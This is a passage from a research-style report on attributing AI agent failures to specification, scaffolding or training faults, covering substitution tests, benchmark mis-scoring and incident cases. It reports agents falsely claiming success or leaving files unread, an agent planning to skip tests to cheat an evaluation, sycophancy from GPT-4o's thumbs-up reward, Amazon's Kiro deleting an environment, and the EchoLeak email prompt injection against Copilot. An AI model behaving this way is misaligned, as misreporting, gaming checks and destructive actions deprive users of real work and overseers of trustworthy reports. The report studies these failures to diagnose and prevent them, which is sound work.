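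Newer work has started to allow for ambiguity. *RecordRoute* (2026) accepts more than one responsible agent and more than one step for the same failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tries to avoid step labels, which it describes as costly and often ambiguous.

### Whether the classes still work in bulk

A developer deciding what to fix first can accept most of this objection, because the totals for each cause need only be roughly right, even though the label on any one run may be debatable. Two engineers might blame steps 4 and 6 of the same run and still agree that the agent misread a tool's output.

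There is some evidence that people agree more on the class than on the step. Three of Barke and colleagues' annotators labelled the same 30 runs using the nine categories, with an average kappa of 0.89. They had helped to develop those categories, so newcomers would probably agree less, but this is clearly better than the 0.64 for steps in Chen's study. The human labels for all 170 runs are also fairly concentrated:

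| What went wrong at the critical step | Retail service | Cloud incidents | Magentic-One | Mixed runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misread a tool's output | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Departed from instructions or plan | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Lacked information needed for the task | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invented, altered or omitted information | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% |
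| Hit a safety or access block | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% |
| Misunderstood the user's goal | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Met a connection or service failure | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Had no tool for the request | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Made an invalid tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

The first two categories account for about 55% of all the runs and for at least 41% in every group. Invalid tool calls are almost absent, probably because agents often recover from them. This scheme counts only the failure that a run did not recover from.

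Random labelling mistakes wouldn't change this picture much. Suppose 600 of 1,000 failures begin with a fabrication and 400 with a broken tool, and the labeller confuses the two 10% of the time each way. The totals will be about 580 and 420, so fabrication is still the larger class. The error in each share stays at about two percentage points however many runs the developer adds.

Mistakes that all go in one direction are a much bigger problem, as Barke and colleagues' results show. Human annotators attributed a third of the retail failures to the agent lacking information it needed. The model identified none of these cases correctly in any of three attempts, with or without the rule violations. A company that relied on the model's totals would have missed the most common cause of its failures. It would probably have looked for defects in the agent, when the agent needed a fuller request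 or a way to ask for one.

Researchers can introduce a similar bias when they select runs. Some benchmark results, for example, omit timeouts and crashes. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour didn't cause the failure, so a count of causes in the other 88 would show no external faults.

Recording only one fault per run also undercounts some classes more than others. Wang and colleagues list seven interface faults among their 95 primary causes. Including the eight software crashes they recorded as second faults would have raised the number of interface faults to 15.

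The choice of definition can matter most. Suppose a verifier accepted the fabrication in each of those 600 runs. A team that labels the step where the false fact entered will report 600 fabrications, while a team that labels the step that should have caught it will report 600 failed checks. These totals would differ even if the labelers within each team agreed perfectly, however many runs they labeled. Totals are useful for choosing what to repair only if the largest classes stay the largest when the definition changes. A developer can test this by having people label a few hundred randomly chosen runs under both definitions.

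## Telling specification, training and scaffolding faults apart

Even when labellers agree on the step where a run went wrong, they may not know what kind of fault caused it. The expense agent's invented cost-centre code could come from a brief that never explained the codes, from scaffolding that dropped the company's list from the model's input, or from a learned habit of filling every blank. The trace could look nearly the same in all three cases. The most direct way to tell these causes apart is to change one part of the agent, keep the rest the same and run the task again.

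### Changing one part at a time

For this substitution test, a developer needs at least four versions of the agent:

- the original
- one with a better brief, which tells the agent to take codes from the company's list and to ask if none fits
- one with repaired scaffolding, which always includes the list in the model's input
- one with a different model

Each version attempts the same tasks from the same starting state. The tasks should include some that the original handled correctly, because a repair can break things that used to work.

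Developers also have to rerun the original version, because agents are inconsistent. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time, rerunning a failed attempt with nothing changed will work half the time. A developer who rewrites the brief, reruns the task once and sees it succeed has learned very little. With 30 runs of each version and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the two versions is about 25 percentage points. With 100 runs of each, it is about 14 points. Reliably detecting a 10-point improvement takes roughly 400 runs of each version.

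| What changed | What a large drop in failures suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chance, or an external fault that has cleared | The agent may have run with different settings the first time |
| Only the brief | A specification fault | The new wording may suppress a bad habit that the model still has |
| Only the scaffolding | A scaffolding fault | A new check may catch the model's mistakes without any defect in the old software |
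| Only the model | A training fault in the old model | The new model may compensate for a bad brief or poor scaffolding |

The last row is probably the easiest to misread. Suppose the user asks the agent to file a hotel bill without saying which of two projects should pay. A stronger model might look at last month's claims and pick the same project. The failures disappear, but the brief is still incomplete, so the failures will return when the user changes projects. To check, the developer could remove the old claims and choose the correct project at random for each run. If the stronger model is now right only half the time, it was guessing. If the weaker model succeeds once the brief names the project, the developer didn't need to replace it.

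A new model may also do worse than the old one because the scaffolding was tuned for the old one, even if the new model's training isn't at fault. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code before each model release because models behave slightly differently, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

The same post describes a small test of this kind, in which Anthropic asked two models to review the code change that had introduced a bug. With access to all the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. This suggests that the older model lacked an ability, but Anthropic plans to fix the problem by giving its reviewing tool access to more code. The post doesn't report a result for Opus 4.7 without that access, so the better model and the extra code may both have been necessary.

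### Why causes don't have shares that add up

A developer who tests repairs one at a time can badly underestimate their combined effect. In an invented example, the expense agent fails 40 tasks, the developer has run each version often enough to rule out chance, and no repair causes new failures.

| Version | Failures left | Failures prevented |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 40 | – |
| Brief fixed | 30 | 10 |
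| Scaffolding fixed | 28 | 12 |
| Both fixed | 5 | 35 |

The separate gains add up to 22, but the joint gain is 35, so at least 13 failures must have needed both repairs. In these runs, the old brief never mentioned the list of codes and the scaffolding never supplied it. Repairing only the brief makes the agent look for a list it can't see, while repairing only the scaffolding gives it the list without explaining what it is for.

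Making both repairs together leaves five failures, which could come from the model, an outside service or a part of the agent that nobody has changed yet. A developer who tried only one repair at a time would see the repairs prevent 22 failures and might blame the other 18 on the model, even though making both repairs together prevents 13 of those 18.

The brief's share of the 35 failures depends on the order of repair. Fixing the brief prevents 10 failures if the developer does it first, and 23 if the developer has already fixed the scaffolding. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives 16.5 for the brief and 18.5 for the scaffolding. These figures add up to 35, but fixing the brief doesn't prevent 16.5 failures in either order. They divide credit between the two repairs and shouldn't guide a decision about which single repair to make.

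The example also shows that the definition of a root cause must be able to apply to a pair of faults, because in at least 13 runs removing either fault alone does not prevent the failure.

Testing every combination solves the problem, but the number of runs grows quickly. Two versions each of the brief, scaffolding and model make eight agents, which require 800 runs at 100 runs each. Starting with everything repaired and undoing one repair at a time takes fewer runs, and it at least reveals the repairs that matter only in combination.

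### Repairs with the same model

Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on ChatDev, a team of agents that writes programs, without changing the model. Better role instructions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and an added check of the program against the overall task raised it by 15.6. In this report's terms, the first is a specification repair and the second is a scaffolding repair.

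Both gains came without retraining, so the model alone did not make those failures inevitable. But the added check may have worked by catching mistakes that a better model would not have made. Cemri and colleagues concluded that simple fixes weren't enough and that such systems needed more fundamental design changes. This may be true, but the experiment can't show whether the remaining failures called for those changes or for a better model.

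Li and colleagues inspected 50 failures for repairs that developers had already made and found a visible fix for 17. They had attributed ten of these failures to something outside the agent, and developers fixed all ten outside the agent. They had attributed the other seven to the agent. Developers fixed the agent itself in four of those cases and changed configuration, a framework or documentation in the other three.

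This match is unlikely to be luck. If the location of a fix were unrelated to the label, all four fixes to the agent would fall among those seven cases only about once in 68 times. However, annotators assigned the labels using records that included the fix when one was available, so some agreement was built in. Li and colleagues also warn that the results don't show whether the repairs worked. A developer may add a retry after an outage, close the report and never learn whether the retry would have prevented the failure.

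*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes a much better controlled experiment, which compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders that all used the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose a balance. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

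With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, about five with Opus 4.1 and about one with Sonnet 4.6. Because the same team structure affected the models so differently, an engineer couldn't say how much of the problem came from the structure without also specifying the model.

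Srinivasan and colleagues then varied the team's design and ran most combinations of model and design about 30 times. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. The table gives average gains over the original team across the models, before and after adjusting for these three behaviours.

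| Change | Gain in safety score | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Safety document from the manager | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

Most of the safety lead's gain disappears after the adjustment, so naming a lead probably helped mainly because somebody then tested the whole program and repaired it. The document hardly changed how often anyone did this. Srinivasan and colleagues think the document made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the work. The gains from the lead and the document add up to 41.6 points when each is tested separately, but using both together gained only 31.8, so the two fixes seem to overlap. This is the opposite of the invented example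 and another reason not to add up gains from separate tests.

The adjustment doesn't prove how the repairs worked, because the researchers didn't control whether agents tested the program. The labelling model also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its labels with quotations. On a second task, a news recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

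The practical result is stronger. Using the lead and document together was the most reliable repair on both tasks, although a team using Opus 4.6 still scored eight points below the single agent on the recommender task. With the lead alone, results varied across models. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder to take responsibility for safety didn't close it either.

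By the definition used here, the failure to make one agent responsible was a specification fault, because better instructions prevented much of the harm. A model that took more initiative might also have prevented it, but Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible and that agents that exceed their assignments can cause harm. The sepsis score also does not penalize unnecessary treatment, so a program that treated every patient would score 100%. The researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard, and someone who cared more about cost might not count the team's choice as a failure.

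### Three kinds of training fault

The Claude models in the sepsis experiment tested the whole program and fixed what they found more often when working alone, so any training fault was not a lack of ability. A model may also have learned an unwanted goal, either because training rewarded the wrong thing or because the model generalized wrongly from a correct reward.

Rohin Shah and colleagues described the wrong-lesson case in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert companion always visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a companion that used the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and collected penalties. The agent could move around well, and the reward was correct. But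 during training, following the companion had earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in order, so the agent got no feedback that distinguished the two goals.

For the expense agent, two checks would help to distinguish the three kinds of fault. The first is to give the agent the list of codes, explain each step, and see whether it can find the right code. The second is to compare how the training reward would score an invented code and a question to the user.

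| Training fault | With clear help, the agent... | The training reward would... |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | still fails | prefer the question |
| Wrongly rewarded goal | usually succeeds | prefer the invented code |
| Goal that generalised wrongly | usually succeeds | prefer the question, but training rarely or never included this situation |

The first check can't easily prove that an ability is missing, because an agent may still fail if the help was poor. The second requires access to the reward and a record of the training tasks, which a company that rents its model won't have. Even the supplier may find more than one fault. If most training forms came with a code, and human raters failed to notice the few invented codes, the model would have had both a poor set of examples and a wrong reward.

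The model's written reasoning can provide more evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an OpenAI agent that wrote out a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping its tests. A plan like that suggests the agent didn't just misunderstand the task. But written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer, and models can learn to hide such plans if training penalises them for writing the plans down.

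The best-documented case of a wrongly rewarded goal in developers' own accounts involves a chatbot. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal's influence. People may give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them, so a model that learns from these ratings can learn to agree.

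Restoring the old model was also a substitution, and it is evidence that the update was at fault. It doesn't show which part was responsible, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's view that the changes had "looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem in combination. The planned repair won't settle this either, because it changes both training and system prompts, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. To find out, OpenAI would have to train versions with and without each change, which is much more expensive than rerunning an agent with a new brief.

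Clear cases of goals that generalised wrongly are harder to find in deployed agents, partly because only the supplier can check how its reward would have scored the behaviour. The coders in the sepsis teams are a possible example. A habit of staying within the assigned task may score well when the task covers the whole job but cause harm when the job is split among nine agents. Srinivasan and colleagues don't describe it this way, and testing this explanation would require looking at how Anthropic trained the models.

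### Model problems that came from somewhere else

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, forgetful and repetitive. Many people would take this for a problem with the model. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product around it:

- On 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, so the model thought less before acting. Anthropic later called this the wrong trade-off and reversed it on 7 April.
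- On 26 March, it introduced a bug in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it kept doing so on every later turn.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

The bug is a clear scaffolding fault. The software kept deleting the model's record of why it had done things, and users saw repeated steps and odd tool choices. Anthropic believes the same bug also made customers reach their usage limits faster, so one repair may have removed two different symptoms. A labeller using MAST might have recorded "loss of conversation history" and "step repetition" without suspecting that the software was deleting the history. In the Kubernetes experiments, memory loss disappeared with the strongest model, but even a strong model can't remember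 text that the scaffolding has removed.

The length limit was a specification fault, although Anthropic had added it because Opus 4.7 tended to write too much. Several weeks of testing revealed no harm. Anthropic found the problem only when it used a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs this involved, and a small drop on one of many evaluations could be chance, though this is less likely since both models showed it. The limit also lowered performance in combination with other changes to the prompt, so removing it from a different prompt might have had little effect.

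A substitution test is informative about users' failures only if the parts left unchanged are the same as the ones users had. Anthropic had difficulty reproducing the bug because its staff were using versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic now plans for more of its staff to use the public version.

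Changing the model can lead to the wrong diagnosis, as an earlier case shows. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure lowered the quality of Claude's responses. InfoQ (2025) describes one that sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another corrupted the text that some servers produced, and a third came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. Each bug caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

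Suppose a company whose agent used Sonnet 4 had switched to another supplier's model that week. The agent would have failed less often, and the company would probably have concluded that Sonnet 4 had a training fault. But the switch would have replaced both the model and the servers that ran it. For the company, the bugs were external faults. It could have got a better answer by running Sonnet 4 through a different cloud provider or repeating the test a few weeks later.

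Outsiders mostly have to take the supplier's word for such explanations. Anthropic attributed the 2025 complaints to "infrastructure bugs alone" in an excerpt quoted by Willison (2025). After the 2026 postmortem, Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their earlier complaints. Anthropic admitted faults in both cases, which makes its accounts more believable, but users couldn't restore the old servers or the faulty build to test whether the explanations were complete.

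### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro agent

Sometimes the people involved can't agree on which part failed. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, had an outage in one region. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that it lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times, as quoted by TechTarget, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

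Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon also denied a report that a second event had affected AWS.

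These accounts of the December outage are compatible. Narrower permissions might have prevented Kiro from deleting the environment, and an agent with the same permissions would have done no harm if it had chosen a smaller repair. If both claims are true, both faults were root causes, and the disagreement is about which deserves the blame. Amazon sells Kiro, so it is hardly neutral, and the employees who spoke to the Financial Times did so anonymously.

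An experiment could test Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused the outage. Investigators could copy the environment, give Kiro the original task and permissions, and count how often it deletes the environment. They could then repeat the test with narrower permissions, other models and human engineers. If Kiro often deleted the environment and engineers with the same broad permissions almost never did, the permissions alone would be a poor explanation. If Kiro deleted it once in a thousand attempts, limiting its permissions would still be worthwhile, but it would be harder to call this a strong tendency of the model.

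Amazon has published no such test, and its internal analysis never became public, according to TechRadar. Its repairs don't settle the question either. They include mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems, which could prevent both a careless grant of permissions and a reckless action by an agent. A human check also failed if the engineer approved the deletion, but Amazon doesn't say in its statement whether that happened.

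### Records that make the test possible

To change one part of an agent and keep the rest the same, an investigator needs to know what the rest was. Ezell and colleagues list three groups of records that investigators need. Activity logs should cover the prompts, the model's reasoning and actions, outside information such as web pages, and the inputs and outputs of each part of the scaffolding. System documentation should include the exact version and settings, and a log of changes to training and software. Tool records should cover permissions, errors and the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it.

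These records help identify different faults. The prompts show what the brief left out. Scaffolding logs could show that a program had deleted the model's reasoning, which would look like mere forgetfulness to a user reading the conversation. Change logs let Anthropic compare the dates of its updates and of complaints. Only training records and access to the model can show whether a reward favoured the wrong behaviour.

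Ezell and colleagues divide causes into system factors, contextual factors and "cognitive errors" such as overlooking an input. They treat cognitive errors as the result of the other two, so an investigator who finds that the agent misunderstood still has to explain why. Their categories also differ slightly from those used here. They would let an investigator record a badly designed reward as a system factor, a contextual factor or both, depending on whether the useful fix was to change the reward or explain the task better.

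EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how missing records can keep investigators from learning why an agent failed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the problem, and the scaffolding had clearly failed to filter the instructions. But the public information doesn't show whether the model mistook the attacker's text for a request from the user, or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. In the first case, training might need to improve the model's ability to tell the sources apart, while in the second it would need to change what the model does with instructions it already recognises as malicious.

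Public databases seldom contain enough detail to answer such questions, because they rely mostly on news articles and voluntary reports. In 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* still described incident analysis as being at an early stage. Ezell and colleagues suggest protecting customers' privacy by putting redacted logs in the initial report and keeping complete logs for investigators who need them.

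Logs also have to be kept until someone notices the failure. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and stored nothing for some customers under separate agreements. Some failures in Wu's assistant went unnoticed for up to 60 days. With a 30-day limit, the records from the start of a failure that long would be gone before anyone noticed it.

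## Classification mistakes that would mislead safety work

An analyst with complete logs can still misread them. Confusing two kinds of planning mistake may waste a developer's afternoon, but recording a software crash as bad judgment by an agent, or a habit of misreporting as a lack of skill, could lead a safety team to spend months on a fix that prevents no failures.

### Blaming an agent for a crash in the software around it

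Who&When, the test set for failure attribution, contains many runs where this mistake is easy to make. While annotating its Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw runs end the same way. The orchestrator sent its model a request to update a record of the team's progress, the model provider's content filter rejected the request, and the run stopped. The script running the experiment then printed a "final answer" that no agent had given.

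A search of the raw text of all 184 logs, which requires no judgment about causes, found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs and none of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. After 25 of the 26 crashes, the script printed its own answer. Who&When's human annotators blamed the orchestrator for only four of those 25 failures and another agent, usually the one that browses the web, for the other 21.

A developer who trusted these labels might retrain the browsing agent instead of fixing the software to handle rejected requests. The labels also distort research on attribution, because a method that learns to attribute these failures to the browsing agent will score well on these runs without finding the crash.

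Some of the 21 labels may still be right. If the browsing agent had already spent 30 steps on the wrong website, the run could have failed even without the filter. To find out, someone would have to resume each run from just before the crash, get the request through, and count how many succeed. Until then, we know only that 26 runs crashed, and fewer may have failed because of the crash.

Two quick checks would expose most such cases before anyone assigns blame. One is to search the logs for provider errors, and the other is to confirm that the final answer appears in an agent's message. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar screen. Before measuring how consistent an agent is, it excludes runs with exhausted credit, a dead sandbox (the isolated machine on which the agent works) or no tool calls. Developers should still report how many runs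 they exclude, since those runs also leave the user without a result.

### Blaming an agent for a scoring error

A benchmark can also record a failure when the agent did what the task required. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 recorded failures of agents that operate websites and desktop software. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The audit found that 23 of the benchmarks' 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong and left another five undecided.

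| Benchmark | Failures audited | Valid result rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker rejected its answer. An OSWorld task involved the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine, and another showed it a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots.

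An analyst who has to find an agent-side cause for each of these failures will probably find one. For example, an agent that keeps reloading a page because a CAPTCHA blocks it looks a lot like an agent that repeats steps for no reason. Worse, a team that used these verdicts in training would reward the agent for getting past the CAPTCHA, which would not improve safety.

The best check is for people to review a random sample of recorded failures with the screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one model found 8 wrongly rejected results instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Reviewers also disagreed about how many verdicts were wrong. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, although this set deliberately contains the hardest cases.

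Because the audit covered only failures, it can't show how many bad runs passed. Sediqin and colleagues examined 84 recorded passes on *Agents' Last Exam*. They reran the benchmark's grader on the saved output, traced where each answer came from, compared the agent's final report with the result, and repeated each task five times. Only 19 of the 84 passed all four checks.

In 10 of 21 recorded passes by one GPT-5.6 model, the agent gave the correct answer without any traceable work behind it. The same was true of one of 22 passes by Claude Opus 5. The models may have calculated some of these answers without writing anything down. But if an agent fills in a plausible number that turns out to be right, a study of failures will leave out the run, even though the same habit could produce a wrong number next time.

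Rerunning the grader exposes a score that doesn't match the saved output, but it won't expose a grader that wrongly rejects a valid answer, because the grader will reject that answer every time.

### Mistaking a tendency for a lack of ability

Suppose an expense agent reports that it has filed a claim, but the expense system has no record of it. Two different failures could end the trace with that same report. The agent may have been unable to tell that the submission failed, or it may have had enough evidence to tell and reported success anyway, because training had rewarded reports of success.

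If the agent couldn't tell that it had failed, a more capable model or a clearer reply from the tool would help. If it could tell, a more capable model might just write more convincing false reports, and the developer would have to change what training rewards. Treating a misreading as dishonesty is also harmful, because an agent trained to admit failure more readily may still misread the tool's reply and may start doubting work it did correctly.

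Agents often report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs of customer-service agents. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in just under half of the failures. One agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card when the database had no record of it. In the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was only 3%. Independent checking may discourage false claims, but only the telecoms tasks allowed it, and they differed from the others in other ways too.

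Some false reports look like plain mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000, then told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 results, which overrode the new default, and the agent apparently hadn't noticed that its change had no effect.

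The results in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) are harder to blame on inability. The researchers asked agents built on 12 models to review file collections small enough to fit in each model's input, and no tool was broken. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as reading it. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap.

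Opening a file is easy, and the agent's record shows which ones it opened. More capable models from the same family were no more honest about incomplete reviews. This is good evidence that the false reports reflect a tendency, though an agent could still lose track during a long run. To test that, a researcher could copy the agent's state at the end of a run and ask the copy which files it had opened. If it lists them correctly, the agent had the information when it wrote the false report. The exact rates shouldn't be applied to other tasks, because Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding after simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

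*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to people in crisis, includes a similar experiment. When a model's reply had failed a criterion, the researchers showed the model a reply that met it. For 85.0% of the marks lost, the model could identify the better reply when told the criterion but didn't prefer that reply when not told. For 4.1%, it couldn't tell the replies apart even with the criterion. Recognising a good reply is easier than writing one, so some of the 85.0% may still reflect an inability to write a good reply.

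Changing an agent's situation can provide stronger evidence of why it failed than reading its traces. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old model, questions it could answer only with a tool, and made the tool fail. The model never made up a value or a false excuse when the tool returned an error, but it did so 45.3% of the time when the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out. Across all types of tool failure, adding one sentence that required the model to declare whether the retrieval had worked before answering cut dishonest replies from 14.10% to 0.87%. The sentence gave the model no new information about the result, so the model could recognise a useless result when it had to check, even though its fabrications look like a failure to notice.

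Failing to notice the error was less of a problem in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), where agents reported a count in 64.4% of runs even after the software warned them it was unreliable. When a short instruction allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found false claims of success in 85.0% of replies to prompts that forced a choice and in almost none of the replies to neutral prompts. The scenarios also differed, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

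These experiments suggest that many false reports come from neither a lack of ability nor a fixed tendency. Developers can often prevent them by adding a sentence to the instructions about what to do when a tool fails, but Sethi and colleagues found no such guidance in the standard prompts of the nine agent frameworks they checked. The tendency to report falsely may still be a training fault that returns when developers leave that sentence out.

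An agent's written reasoning sometimes helps to show whether it failed knowingly or by mistake. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes models that correctly identify a constraint and then argue their way past it, which is different from overlooking it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) has a label for submitting work that the model knows is bad. But the absence of such reasoning proves little, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what models are doing. Sediqin and colleagues therefore label a report as false without claiming that the agent knew it was.

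An essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, calls overselling work "apparent success seeking" and suggests that it may come from poor grading of hard-to-check work during training. There is some support for this. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts for merely looking successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled in 93.6% of incomplete reviews, though they might have been even worse without it.

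Whether annotators label a failure "lack of ability" can also depend on something as trivial as the order in which they apply their definitions. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) sorts 2,100 failures into four classes, but 147 of them fit both "capability" and a class called "clock". Capability is the smallest class, at 17.3%, if annotators apply the clock definition first, but the second largest, at 24.3%, if they reverse the order. Publishing both counts would expose the problem. A single failed test is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a model that has the ability can fail due to the prompt's format, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

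### Counting only failures that leave an error message

An analyst who looks only for failed tests and error messages will miss bad work that produces neither. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* tested seven agent frameworks on 150 security-related programming tasks, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and very old model. The study checked whether the code was valid and passed functional tests, which is where many evaluations stop, then ran a security scanner and scored the code for signs that an attacker could exploit it.

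Of 1,030 usable runs, 252 passed the functional tests but raised a security concern. Manual review confirmed a weakness in 170. In one case, the agent had to repair a program that ran a command built from outside input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

A count of failed tests would include none of the 170 cases. The true number is probably higher, because nobody manually reviewed code that the scanner and the scoring had not flagged. The cases are not independent, though, since in 107 of them at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness in the same task. All the frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, so the overlap may be due more to the model or the tasks than to the frameworks.

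Adding a language model as a judge may not solve the problem. Advani found that judges tended to rate a run as less successful when the agent admitted failure than when it falsely claimed success. They seemed to treat confident closing language as a sign that the work was complete. A developer who compared two agents this way might choose the one that misreports.

It is better to check the actual results of a random sample of apparent successes, for instance by looking for a refund in the database. More tests of the kind already in use may add little. The assistant that Wu studied had 4,286 unit tests, but its longest-lasting failures were in the connections between components, where no test ran.

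### Ranking by frequency when the harm is rare

The same security study shows that ranking weaknesses by frequency can give a different order from ranking them by danger. A higher exploitability score means there are more signs that an attacker could use the weakness.

| Silent failure | Cases | Mean exploitability score | Rated critical or high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent left out a security measure | 82 | 10.7 | 48 (59%) |
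| Agent added a new weakness | 52 | 8.0 | 5 (10%) |
| Agent's security measure was incomplete | 36 | 17.7 | 22 (61%) |

A team that addressed problems in order of frequency would deal with new weaknesses before incomplete measures, although incomplete measures produced more than four times as many serious cases. An incomplete measure can also reassure a reviewer who sees that some protection exists. Frequency isn't always misleading, since missing security measures were the most common problem and accounted for 17 of the 22 critical cases. The exploitability score is only a rough guide because a program calculates it by looking for patterns in the code.

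The most harmful failures may be too rare to appear in the data at all. If a failure occurs with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives a rough upper limit on a failure that nobody has seen:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 runs without a leak of private data, the true leak rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that performs a million runs a year would leak data about 3,000 times. Yet a ranking of failures by their frequency in those 1,000 runs would put leaks at the bottom, with a count of zero.

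Developers can avoid this mistake by rating severity separately from frequency and by creating tests in which a severe failure could occur. For example, they will learn more about leaks by giving an agent a customer list and a plausible request to share it than by running another thousand ordinary tasks.

### Closing a case as user error

"User error" is a convenient label for developers because it leaves them with nothing to fix. It can be accurate, for instance when someone ignores a clear warning, but the design can also make a user's mistake likely, as critics might say of the permissions in the Kiro outage.

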